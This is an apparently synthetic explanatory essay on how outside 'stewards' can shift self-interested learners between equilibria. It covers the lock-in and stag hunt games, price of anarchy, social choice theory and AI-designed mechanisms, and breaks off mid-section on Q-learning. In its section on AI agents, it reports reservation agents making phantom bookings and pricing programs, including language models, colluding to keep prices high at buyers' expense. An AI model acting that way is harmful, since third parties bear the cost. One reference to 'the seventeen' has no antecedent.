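# Stewardship of collective outcomes: how an outside actor can move self-interested learners from one equilibrium to another

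## What a steward is, and why groups of learners get stuck

A steward of a collective outcome is an outside actor who influences how a population of people or programs behaves without commanding its members. Regulators, online platforms and designers of technical protocols are often in this position. For a time, they can change the rewards for an action, what the members know, or who some of the members are. Stewards have a role because self-interested members can settle into a pattern that is bad for all of them and stay there.

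The lock-in game is a small example of how a group can get stuck. Members of a large population meet in pairs, and each uses either an old technology or a new one. Two users of the old technology get 1 each, two users of the new one get 2 each, and members of a mismatched pair get 0 because their devices don't work together. If everyone uses the old technology, a member who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, even though everyone would get 2 if they all switched.

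A game consists of agents, the actions open to each, and the payoff each agent gets from every combination of actions. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no agent would gain by being the only one to change. The lock-in game has one equilibrium in which everyone uses the old technology and another in which everyone uses the new one, and the definition does not favour the better one.

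A learner is an agent that adjusts its behaviour from experience to raise its own payoff. When everyone else uses the old technology, a learner that occasionally tries the new one gets 0 each time and goes back to the old one. This is the right response to what the others are doing. The population is therefore stuck even though no learner has made a mistake, and more accurate learning would not free it.

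Much of the theory of learning in games does not address this problem. Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2013), in *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy*, observed that nearly all results up to then showed only that agents converge to some equilibrium, even though a game's worst equilibrium can be far worse than its best. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) makes much the same point, that proofs of convergence do not establish which equilibrium the agents reach or whether it is desirable.

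### Two games with the same threshold

Which equilibrium the learners reach depends on where they start. Let *x* be the share of the population that uses the old technology. A user of the old technology meets another such user with probability *x*, and so earns *x* on average. A user of the new one earns 2(1 − *x*). The old technology therefore beats the new one by

*x* − 2(1 − *x*) = 3*x* − 2,

which is positive only when *x* is above 2/3. Above that share, learners drift towards the old technology, and below it they drift towards the new one. The share 2/3 is the tipping threshold, the boundary between two basins of attraction. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to a given equilibrium. Here the bad equilibrium has the basin from 2/3 to 1, and the good equilibrium has all the rest. At exactly 2/3 both technologies pay the same and the population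 could in principle rest there, but the slightest disturbance would send it one way or the other.

The second game is the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Each member of a pair either hunts stag, which takes two, or gathers food alone. Two hunters get 5 each. A hunter paired with a gatherer gets 0 while the gatherer gets 4, and two gatherers get 2 each. When a share *p* of the population hunts, hunting earns 5*p* on average and gathering earns 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so hunting beats gathering by

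5*p* − 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2.

The threshold is again 2/3, but this time the smaller range of starting points leads to the good equilibrium. Hunting spreads without outside help only once more than two thirds of the population already hunt.

That the two formulas agree is no accident, as the payoffs show when they stand side by side.

| Own action | Partner's action | Own payoff, stag hunt | Own payoff, lock-in game |
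|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt / old | Hunt / old | 5 | 1 |
| Gather / new | Hunt / old | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt / old | Gather / new | 0 | 0 |
| Gather / new | Gather / new | 2 | 2 |

Subtracting 4 from the payoff of every agent whose partner hunts turns the stag hunt into the lock-in game, with hunting in place of the old technology. An agent can't control its partner's choice in that round, so the subtraction doesn't affect which action pays better. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) uses this step to treat the two games as the same for the purposes of learning. But the subtraction does change the agents' welfare, because it removes the benefit of 4 that each hunter gives its partner, which self-interested learners ignore. A steward who watches only which way the population is moving therefore can't tell whether it is moving towards the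 better outcome. To tell, the steward must know both which action currently pays more and how much the agents get at each equilibrium.

Game theorists call an equilibrium payoff-dominant if it gives every agent more than the other equilibria do. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action gives the higher payoff when half the population plays each action. Both formulas give −1/2 at one half, so gathering is risk-dominant in the stag hunt and the new technology is risk-dominant in the lock-in game. The new technology is also payoff-dominant. In the stag hunt, hunting is payoff-dominant, but gathering is the safer choice for someone who has no idea what the others will do. In games of this kind, the risk-dominant equilibrium also has the larger basin, because the half-and-half population lies inside it.

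The stag hunt is therefore the harder case for a steward. Starting from a population of gatherers, the steward has to get more than two thirds of them to hunt before hunting sustains itself, and hunting then unravels if more than a third go back to gathering. In the lock-in game, the steward has to move only a little over a third of the population off the old technology, and the new equilibrium survives until more than two thirds revert. The size of a basin indicates where a population would probably end up from an arbitrary start. The population in the lock-in game is stuck in the smaller basin because the old technology came first, so it started at *x* = 1.

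The exact size of a basin also depends on who is learning. The figures of one third and two thirds hold for a large population that a single share describes. Panageas and Piliouras studied two separate learners, each with its own starting probability of hunting, *p*₁ and *p*₂, so that the possible starting points fill a square. Their learners follow replicator dynamics, a rule under which an action gains probability in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the learner's current average. For the stag hunt this gives

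d*p*₁/d*t* = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)(3*p*₂ − 2),

and the same with the two learners exchanged. Along any path of this system one particular combination of the two probabilities stays constant, and from it Panageas and Piliouras derived the boundary between the basins:

*p*₂ = ½(1 − *p*₁ + √(1 + 2*p*₁ − 3*p*₁²)).

The curve passes through the point where both learners hunt with probability 2/3. If one learner starts out hunting half of the time, the other must start above about 81% for the pair to end up hunting. About 26% of the square lies on the hunting side of the curve and about 74% on the gathering side, so two learners with starting habits chosen at random miss the better equilibrium roughly three times in four.

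Random mistakes can move a group out of a bad equilibrium without a steward. *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (2015) notes that noise, meaning occasional choices of a worse-paying action, lets players select good equilibria in coordination games through a simple and natural process. Such noise can help in the lock-in game, but noise of the standard kind favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in the stag hunt is gathering. Even in the lock-in game, a large population may take a very long time to switch, because more than a third of its members would have to try the new technology by mistake at about the same time.

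### What a change of equilibrium is worth

Two ratios measure how much is at stake. The price of anarchy is the greatest total welfare that any combination of actions could produce, divided by total welfare at the worst equilibrium. The price of stability has the same numerator, divided by total welfare at the best equilibrium. *Distance Preservation Games* (2025) states both in these terms and attributes the first to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou and the second to Anshelevich and colleagues. (Where a game is about costs, as with traffic delays, authors turn the fractions over, so that 1 still means no loss.)

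For a pair in the stag hunt, the greatest total is 10 and the worst equilibrium gives 4, so the price of anarchy is 2.5. In the lock-in game, it is 4/2 = 2. The price of stability is 1 in both games because the best outcome is itself an equilibrium. The lock-in game also has an unstable resting point, where two thirds use the old technology and everyone earns only 2/3 on average. Counting that point as an equilibrium raises the price of anarchy to 3. Panageas and Piliouras report the two versions of the measure in separate columns. The lower figure is more useful to a steward, since learners come to rest at an unstable point only from a vanishingly small set of starting points.

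The price of anarchy divided by the price of stability equals welfare at the best equilibrium divided by welfare at the worst, because the greatest possible total cancels out. This ratio is the most that a steward can gain by changing equilibria without permanently changing the rules. It is 2.5 in the stag hunt and 2 in the lock-in game. If the price of stability is above 1, some loss remains at every equilibrium, and only a lasting change of rules can remove it. Such changes belong to mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested agents to a chosen kind of outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two agents does better by exploiting the other, whatever the other does. The game therefore has a single equilibrium, so the two ratios are equal and a temporary intervention has no lasting benefit.

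Other games fall in between. In a distance preservation game, agents choose places on a line, and each wants to keep certain distances from certain others. According to *Distance Preservation Games*, the price of anarchy never exceeds 2. When the agents' wishes are symmetric, the price of stability is 1, so any loss comes from being at the wrong equilibrium. Without symmetry, the price of stability can come arbitrarily close to 2. In those cases the best equilibrium is almost as bad as the worst, so a steward who could only move the agents between equilibria could improve the outcome very little.

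Lowering the price of anarchy can also raise the price of stability. *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* (2021) concerns games in which agents, such as drivers, share resources that slow down as more agents use them. When a designer sets the tax on each resource separately, the rule that minimizes the price of anarchy leaves the price of stability equal to it. Charging each agent for the delay it causes others always achieves a price of stability of 1, but results in a higher price of anarchy. A designer who can also steer the agents to a good equilibrium therefore has reason to prefer the second rule, while one who expects no further influence has reason to prefer the first.

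Both ratios describe extremes. Panageas and Piliouras proposed an average that weights each equilibrium by the size of its basin. With two separate learners, the average payoff per agent in the lock-in game is then about 1.74 out of a possible 2, a ratio of 1.15. In the stag hunt it is 2.79 out of a possible 5, a ratio of about 1.79. The average assumes that every starting point is equally likely. Under that assumption the lock-in game hardly needs a steward, but for a population that already uses the old technology the ratio is 2.

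### Where the word comes from

The term stewardship came to this area from the study of animal and human groups. *Stewardship of global collective behavior* (Bak-Coleman, Alfano and colleagues, 2021) argued that communication technology had reshaped human social networks with poorly understood consequences. It called for the study of collective behaviour to become a "crisis discipline", like medicine or conservation biology, that gives policymakers and regulators usable advice for the stewardship of social systems. The researchers considered this urgent because disturbed complex systems show "finite resilience" and then change suddenly and often irreversibly, as quoted in a Santa Fe Institute news release. The paper also states that "There is no viable hands-off approach", a sentence highlighted by Stephen Downes, a commentator on learning technology.

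Kang Hao Cheong and Michael Jones objected in a letter reprinted in MindBlog's *A debate over stewardship of global collective behavior* (2021). They accepted the paper's diagnosis but found no remedy in it that anyone could use at once. They wrote that assembling an international coalition of experts would be like founding a weather bureau while a hurricane is making landfall. They wanted people to start reducing the scale of social systems locally and immediately.

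Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021), in *Reply to Cheong and Jones*, answered that it was unclear what scale reduction would involve in practice, and asked whether any large voluntary reduction of this kind had ever succeeded. They added that rapid shocks to complex systems are a classic cause of cascading failure. In response to the proposal that scientists should simply raise their voices together, they pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, when a united scientific message failed to move political leaders. They thought that academics should not engage in large-scale social engineering and that the paper's purpose was to raise the alarm.

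Cheong and Jones were right that a call for research is not a remedy, though their own proposal was hardly more definite. The warning about shocks matters more for what follows, because a temporary intervention is a deliberate shock. In the lock-in game, we can work out beforehand where a push will lead, since the payoffs are known and there are only two places to end up. But the exchange was about information systems, above all social media, and in 2021 nobody knew enough about the world's social networks to make that kind of prediction.

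Game theorists had been studying the same role for years under other names. In *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, Balcan, Blum and Mansour start from games with a high price of anarchy and a low price of stability, and ask how far an advertising campaign can move behaviour from a bad equilibrium to a good one when only some players follow the advice. Their later paper calls the steward a "helpful central agency". *Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games by Exposing Global Information* (2011) has a "weak central authority" that knows and suggests a good equilibrium. *Timing Matters* (2016) asks more generally how little guidance from a central authority is enough to get the agents close to the best equilibrium. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), the steward is a "principal", the economist's word for someone who sets incentives for others,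 and has to infer what the agents want and how they learn.

The two lines of work have since come closer together. Wolfram Barfuss, one of the seventeen, returned to the subject with a different group in *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes learning agents with basins of attraction like those derived above, and suggests that technical standards and cultural norms are examples of a group entering one equilibrium rather than another. Near the edge of a basin, a tiny difference in one agent's initial willingness to cooperate determined where both agents ended up. The agents also showed hysteresis, meaning that their present behaviour depended on past conditions, which allows a temporary change to have a permanent effect.

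### The means at a steward's disposal

The target is the equilibrium or outcome that the steward tries to bring about. To move a population towards it, a steward can change everyone's payoffs for a limited interim phase, after which the original game returns. More narrowly, it can pay for only one choice until enough of the population has moved. It can also reduce the payments as the agents learn to prefer the target without them. Advice costs less than payment, and the steward gives it by telling agents which equilibrium is better and asking them to play their part in it. Committed members, who take the target action whatever it earns them, directly increase the share of the population taking it. A steward who takes part in the game can also choose its own moves so that the others learn to respond with the target action.

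A steward may instead try to leave the system with only one stable equilibrium. In *Agentic Hives* (2026), a theoretical study of AI systems made up of several families of agents, several stable equilibria coexist when the families' effects on one another exceed a critical strength. In this model, an operator can either weaken those effects, for instance by isolating families or limiting how often they interact, or leave them unchanged and use a temporary shock to preferences to move the system from one equilibrium to another.

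### Why the question arises for AI agents

Companies now deploy AI agents that buy, book and negotiate for different users, and nobody controls all of them. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect such agents to form their own economic layer, which they call a sandbox economy. They classify these economies by origin (designed or emergent) and by permeability, the extent to which the agent economy and the human economy affect each other. They argue that, unless something changes, a vast and permeable agent economy will emerge by accident. Steering such an economy towards equilibria of abundance and fair distribution, and away from scarcity and conflict, requires many separate parties to coordinate, which is difficult.

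Speed also makes a steward's job harder. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards in place beforehand. They cite as a precedent the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that many researchers attribute to interactions between automated trading programs. A steward of such a population may not have time to find the threshold once the agents have begun to cross it.

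A group of agents can reach a bad outcome even when each agent does exactly what its designers asked. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined case in which three rival reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that deploying a powerful system in a social setting is itself an intervention, since it changes which actions are rewarded, and that details such as timing and scale may decide which basin the population ends up in. On this view, a company that releases an agent may unintentionally move a population from one equilibrium to another. They suspect that greater capability makes the problem worse, because more capable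 systems exploit opportunities faster and so disrupt existing arrangements sooner. They have not measured this effect, but the lock-in game already shows why capability alone would not solve the problem.

Some experimental evidence suggests that populations of AI agents settle into conventions as people do. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which interacting language models developed shared conventions and strong collective biases, although the individual models had no such biases. The experiment involved only two competing conventions among otherwise similar agents, so it is close to the lock-in game and rather far from a real market. Lee and colleagues hold that no existing system is yet a full society of AI agents, which would have independent objectives, shared rules, real autonomy and large scale. The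 steward they have in mind is the provider of the platform on which the agents meet. For example, if agents in a prediction market copied the earliest bets and suppressed minority views, the provider could delay publishing overall positions or reward diverse information.

A platform provider can do this because it controls the place where the agents interact. Tomašev and colleagues describe permeability, by contrast, as a collective property that results from many people's choices and that no single actor controls, so making an agent economy less permeable would itself require solving a collective action problem. Barfuss and colleagues make a similar point about the climate, where no outside actor has enough power to enforce cooperation.

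## Choosing which outcome to aim for, and who may choose it

A steward's choice of target is easiest when one equilibrium is better for every agent, as with the new technology in the lock-in game and hunting in the stag hunt. A move to that equilibrium would be acceptable under almost every rule for judging outcomes.

Even then, the steward must check whom the payoffs leave out. When competing pricing programs learn to keep prices high, every seller gains, but the buyers, who are not players in the game, pay more. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing programs, some of them language models, reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. A steward who looked only at the learners' payoffs would encourage this. Some players can also lose during the move to a new equilibrium. The first users to switch technology earn 0 until others join them, and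 a user who leaves the market before then never makes up the loss.

More often, different equilibria suit different members, and the steward needs some way of weighing one member's gain against another's loss.

### Three equilibria and four rules

Suppose a population consists of three groups of equal size, and learning can settle at any of three equilibria.

| Equilibrium | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product | Lowest payoff |
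|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 40 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 60 | 3 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 42.9 | 3.5 |

Moving from any one of these equilibria to another leaves at least one group worse off. Classical utilitarianism favors A, which has the highest total payoff. The maximin rule, a version of a principle of the philosopher John Rawls, favors C, where the worst-off group gets the most. A third rule, from John Nash's theory of bargaining, favors the equilibrium with the largest product of the groups' gains over their fallbacks. A group's fallback is what it would get without an agreement. If every fallback is zero, this rule favors B. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) gives a rule of this form for aligning AI with many people at once, which is to choose whatever maximizes the product of their utilities.

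Voting can choose an outcome without any arithmetic on payoffs. Groups 2 and 3 prefer B to A, and groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B wins every pairwise majority vote.

The choice of rule can determine whether a change counts as harm. Trivedi and colleagues define the "equilibrium selection risk" of deploying an AI system as the welfare lost when the deployment shifts a population from one equilibrium to another. They leave the measure of welfare open and give the sum and the minimum as examples. A shift from A to C lowers the sum by 3.5 but raises the minimum by 1.5.

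These verdicts also depend on the units. Suppose the steward decides that a point of payoff is worth only half as much to group 1 as to the others, and halves that group's numbers. The equilibria become A (5, 2, 2), B (2.5, 4, 3) and C (1.75, 3.5, 3.5). B now has the highest sum, the highest minimum payoff and the highest product. In this example, the apparent disagreement between theories of justice came from how payoffs were compared across groups.

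The product rule avoids this problem, because halving one group's payoffs halves all three products and leaves their order unchanged. But its choice does depend on the fallback. If group 1 would get 3 without an agreement, its gains are 7, 2 and 0.5, the products are 28, 24 and about 6, and the rule picks A. A group that already does well can therefore pull the target towards the outcome it prefers, which matters if the steward uses the present equilibrium as the fallback.

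If the groups can pay one another, some of the conflict disappears. At A, group 1 could give 2.2 to group 2 and 1.6 to group 3, leaving payoffs of (6.2, 4.2, 3.6). Every group would then do better than at B or C. But the payments have to continue for as long as the population stays at A, so a temporary intervention can't provide them. And if the population is already at A, group 1 has no reason to agree to them.

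### When majorities go round in circles

Majority voting produced a clear winner above because of the particular payoffs. Take three other equilibria, with payoffs to groups 1, 2 and 3 of A (3, 1, 2), B (2, 3, 1) and C (1, 2, 3). Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. A steward who starts at A and follows each majority will move the population to C, then to B, then back to A, endlessly. At every step two groups gain 1 and the other loses 2. The sum, the product and the lowest payoff are the same at all three equilibria, so the cycle improves none of them, and the population bears the burden of each move.

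The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Stopping after a fixed number of votes does not solve the problem, because the order of the votes then determines the winner. If the population votes first between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B. A steward who chooses the order can therefore get any of the three outcomes and truthfully report that a majority approved it.

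The earlier example avoids this because its preferences are single-peaked. Its equilibria run from least to most equal in the order A, B, C. Each group has a favourite on this line and likes the others less as they get further from it in either direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never cycles when preferences have this form and the number of voters is odd. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, here group 2. Such preferences are likely when people judge the options by one shared consideration, such as cost, even if they disagree about the ideal amount.

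### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other way of combining rankings would do better than majority voting. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the alternatives and return a collective ranking, and imposed five conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
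- If everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.
- The collective order of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that with more than two alternatives no rule meets all five. Majority voting fails the second condition, as the cycle shows.

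Arrow's theorem implies that no procedure based on rankings alone is faultless in every case a steward might face. The theorem does not apply when there are only two equilibria, as in the stag hunt and the lock-in game. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only rule that accepts any combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changes in the vote. Arrow's theorem is also no obstacle when a steward has good reason to think that preferences are single-peaked.

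Comparing welfare between people is another way to avoid the impossibility. The sum and the maximin rule both satisfy the remaining conditions, because they use information that a ranking does not contain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, the sum requires the steward to compare people's gains and losses, so that one person's gain of 2 counts for twice another's gain of 1, whereas maximin requires the steward to know who is worse off than whom. Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility returns if the strength of each person's feelings is measured on a private scale, with no link between the scales.

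Arrow thought that comparisons of utility between people had no meaning. Sen replied that a planner who evaluates outcomes may need these comparisons, even if they have no place in an election. A steward often does both jobs, first working out which equilibrium is better and then asking people to accept it, and the two jobs have different standards.

A steward who takes this escape must defend comparing one person's welfare with another's. If welfare is a feeling, nobody can observe two people's feelings on one scale. If it is the satisfaction of desires, someone content with cheap food may count as no worse off than someone satisfied only by caviar, which seems unfair to the person with modest tastes. Resources such as income or working time are easier to compare, but they say less about how well a life is going. For software agents, multiplying a program's reward by ten does not change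 which action is best for it, so adding up rewards across programs means little until someone has translated them into consequences for people.

### Letting people vote on a mechanism

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), a group mostly at DeepMind, tried to avoid choosing a welfare rule. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, they trained an AI system to design a policy that people would vote for. Four players each received some coins in every round and chose how many to put into a common fund, which then grew by 60%. One player always received 10 coins, and the other three received equal amounts of 10 or fewer. When the fund is shared equally, each coin contributed returns only 0.4 of a coin to the player who gave it, so each player does better by leaving the contributions to others.

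The question was how to divide the fund. The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate the contributions of earlier human players. Those people had tended to vote for whichever scheme paid them more relative to their starting coins, so the researchers based the virtual players' voting rule on this pattern. A reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error to maximize a score, then searched for the scheme that won the most virtual votes. New groups of people played ten rounds under this scheme and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again. Each scheme's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference.

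| Rival scheme | Share voting for the AI's scheme |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for all | 66.2% (513 of 776) |
| Each player's own contribution, plus its growth | 60.8% (450 of 740) |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 54.5% (951 of 1,744) |
| A scheme trained on perfectly self-interested virtual players | 57.2% (421 of 736) |
| Trained and paid human referees | 62.4% (244 voters) |

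The winning scheme favoured poorer players who gave a large fraction of what they had, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. When starting coins were most unequal, it got 47.4% of the vote against the third rival, which was not reliably different from an even split.

When players started with unequal coins, the fourth rival paid mainly the three poorer players, who were a majority. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less, including the majority the scheme was meant to please. Majority support is not enough for a steward to sustain an outcome if the minority's best response is to withdraw.

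Koster and colleagues acknowledged that a system trained to win votes could sacrifice a minority, and suggested building protections into its objective. They also rejected the idea of "AI government", and saw the method as a way to develop policies for elected people to adopt or refuse. The method has another limit when the choice is between equilibria. Their players tried both schemes before voting and could go back. A population that has crossed a tipping threshold can't return to the old equilibrium as easily, so it must usually vote on at least one outcome it has not experienced.

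Later work by several of the same researchers replaced votes with a welfare measure. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an AI planner to maximize the total that four players kept. The planner handed out resources from a shared pool of up to 200 units, and players kept as much as they liked and returned the rest, which grew by 40%. Dividing the pool equally usually led to its collapse. Giving players resources in proportion to what they had returned kept more games going, but it permanently excluded anyone who returned nothing even once, and no game under that rule reached round 40 with all four players still active.

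The AI planner produced about 150% more surplus than the proportional rule, with less inequality. It cut off players who returned nothing, but typically for one to five rounds, and then made a generous offer to bring them back. It also shared more equally when the pool was full. The researchers summarized this behavior in a simple rule that divides a fraction (*R*/200)²² of a pool of *R* units equally and the rest in proportion to past returns. The rule divides about a tenth of the pool equally at 180 units and all of it at 200.

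A retrained version of the AI planner then produced higher total earnings than the simple rule, but with more inequality, and players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The instructions explained how the simple rule worked but stated only the AI planner's goal, so players may have preferred the simple rule partly because they knew how it worked. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this approach alongside related efforts to learn auction rules and tax policies.

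### Why prediction cannot replace participation

Trivedi and colleagues argue against skipping the vote and acting on a prediction instead, as a steward might do if virtual players predict real ones so well. Their argument is about a powerful AI system that models everyone around it and optimizes accordingly, but a regulator or platform with a good enough model would be in the same position.

They first doubt that the prediction is possible, because a large intervention creates conditions with no precedent in the data, people react to being modelled, and the number of possible joint responses is enormous. They also make an argument, on several grounds, that would hold even if the prediction were perfect.

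One concern is legitimacy. People affected by an important decision should be able to contest it, demand reasons and contribute what only they know, and a correct forecast doesn't let them do any of these. Trivedi and colleagues add that an arrangement coordinates people only while they accept it. Once they see it as illegitimate, they resist, work around it or leave. A steward may therefore fail to keep people at the chosen equilibrium, since one that survives ordinary deviations may not survive an organized refusal.

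They also appeal to lasting, reasonable disagreement about values. Any objective function favours some values over others and so settles a dispute that a democratic society may have left open on purpose. In the example above, a steward who predicts every group's payoff exactly still can't tell from those predictions which of the three equilibria, A, B or C, is best.

The hardest problem is that an intervention can change what people want. Suppose a steward moves the population from A (10, 2, 2) to C (3.5, 3.5, 3.5), and after some years group 1 values equality and would not go back. Group 1 would have objected if polled before the move, but everybody would be in favour if polled afterwards. The steward can't cite the later approval as independent support, because the intervention produced it. The earlier objection has the same weakness, since life at A may have shaped it.

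Trivedi and colleagues treat legitimacy as a limit on which solutions are admissible, and refuse to trade it off against efficiency. The claim that people are owed a hearing supports so strict a limit only for readers who already accept that claim, and the practical point about resistance does not support it, because resistance comes in degrees and a steward might accept some of it for a large enough gain. Participation also does not rule out cycles, though discussion may make them less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to the single-peaked form in which majority voting works.

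AI can support public participation without replacing it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes the "Habermas Machine", a system that drafts group statements from people's opinions and criticisms. Participants often preferred its drafts to those of human mediators. The same paper cites a study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which AI agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's default positions as they debated. If a steward consulted such agents instead of the public, the answers could reflect those defaults rather than public opinion.

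### Leaving a bad equilibrium alone is also a choice

The steward's best defense is that nobody consented to the present equilibrium either. In the lock-in game, people use the old technology only because it came first. If a steward could move them all but doesn't, each gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) distinguishes who or what controls an outcome from whether the people affected authorized that control. An inherited convention controls outcomes even though nobody picks each one. People at a bad equilibrium may put up little resistance only because they have no way out or would be worse off if they objected, so their lack of resistance is poor evidence of consent.

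*From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025) shows that a default can influence behaviour even when people are free to depart from it. In a game about a shared resource, people took more when the default was to take a lot and less when it was to take little. Both effects faded, but the effect of the low default faded faster. A steward who leaves a default in place is therefore not neutral, though in this game the influence was temporary.

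Waiting for everyone to agree on an outcome also carries risk. Trivedi and colleagues invoke the Collingridge dilemma: by the time a technology's harms are undeniable, it is entrenched and hard to change. They use it to argue against waiting for proof before rethinking AI research, but it applies equally to a steward who waits for agreement.

If any change required unanimity, the population in the first example would stay at whichever equilibrium it reached first, because every move between A, B and C hurts some group. Requiring a two-thirds vote also favors the present state, but less strongly. Favoring the present state may be reasonable, much as it is for a court to presume innocence, but it needs a justification.

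The reply is strongest where everyone gains, as in the lock-in game. Where some lose, it shows only that inaction needs a defence too. It doesn't give any particular steward the right to choose, and a legislature or the members themselves may have a better claim. The outcome chosen also depends on who chooses it, whether that is a regulator maximizing a total, the groups bargaining with each other, or each group acting alone as taxes change.

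### Consent, appeal and disclosure

A steward who wants consent must first decide whose consent is needed. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes a way for the public to take part in governing AI agents, treats this as a prior question that its own mechanism cannot answer. It warns that willingness to contribute is not the same as welfare, and that a minimum level of participation helps prevent capture by a few but does not prove legitimacy. For a population of pricing programs, the list of affected people would have to include the buyers.

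The steward must then decide how much agreement is enough. Farzulla starts from the demanding principle that nobody should be bound by a commitment they did not authorize, with more weight for those who have more at stake. He writes the general rule as

(stakes of those who consent) ÷ (stakes of everyone affected) ≥ *θ*.

His principle is unanimity, the case *θ* = 1, and he insists that any lower threshold relaxes it. Suppose we measure a group's stake by how much its payoff would change. In the first example, a move from A to B lowers group 1's payoff by 5 points and raises the others' by 2 and 1. Two of the three groups are in favour, but they hold only 3/8 of the stakes, or 37.5%. For a move from C to B, the groups in favour hold 80% of the stakes. If everyone votes in their own interest, a threshold of one half approves a move exactly when total gains at least equal total losses. This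 is the utilitarian sum again, so a steward who weights votes by stakes must still compare welfare between people.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which maps the points in AI development where the public could exercise control, warns against reducing democracy to adding up preferences. Adding up preferences leaves out, among other things, a right of appeal, which lets someone point out that the steward has measured a payoff wrongly or overlooked a group. The timing of an appeal matters a great deal when behaviour shows hysteresis. In the lock-in game, if the steward stops before the threshold, the population can drift back unaided. Once the move is complete, reversing it after a successful appeal would require getting more than two thirds of users to return. Appeals must therefore come before the population reaches the threshold, or the steward must set aside enough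 money to reverse the change.

None of this works unless people know about the plan. At a minimum, the steward would have to publish the target, the rule that selected it, how that rule weighs different people's payoffs against each other, the date on which support ends and who bears the cost in the meantime. Members who know the plan may delay switching in the hope of a larger payment, but disclosure can also help, since a user who expects everyone else to adopt the new technology has a strong reason to adopt it too. In the shared-pool experiments, the fully explained rule did as well as the first AI planner and only slightly worse than the retrained one, so at least in that game, the players lost little from openness.

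## Mapping the equilibria and how the agents learn

To move agents to a target equilibrium, a steward needs to know which other equilibria exist, where the thresholds between them lie, how fast the agents adapt, and by what rule. The equilibria and thresholds depend on how the agents learn as well as on the payoffs. In the stag hunt, hunting stag starts to spread among some learners when 67% of them do it, but among others only at 82%. If the learners experiment enough, stag hunting can't last.

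### Replicator dynamics

For a large population in which a share *p* hunts, the replicator dynamics introduced earlier become

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(3*p* − 2).

The last factor is the payoff advantage of hunting, and the other two slow the change when nearly everyone does the same thing. The change also takes longer when the population starts closer to the threshold of 2/3. The share of hunters takes 3.3 units of time to fall from 50% to 1%, 4.6 units from 60%, and 11.4 units from 66.6%.

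The equation describes a population whose members copy whoever is doing better. Barfuss (2024) points out in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* that imitation makes most sense when everyone has the same actions and payoffs, and is harder to justify when people can't see what others do. The equation also fits a single agent that makes an action more likely each time it pays off. In *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, Geng, Barfuss and Chen (2026) credit Börgers and Sarin with this link, which holds for a rule called Cross learning.

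Under replicator dynamics, an action that nobody uses never comes back, and a habit gets harder for a steward to undo the longer it lasts. Suppose a population has been gathering instead of hunting for 100 units of time, and a subsidy then makes hunting better than gathering by 1. Hunting needs roughly 200 units to recover to half the population, because the ratio of hunters to gatherers fell twice as fast as it now grows. Agents that keep experimenting don't have this problem.

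### Q-learning and temperature

A Q-learner keeps an estimate *Q* of what each action earns. After receiving a reward *r*, it moves the estimate for the action it took a fraction *α* of the way towards *r*:

*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*).

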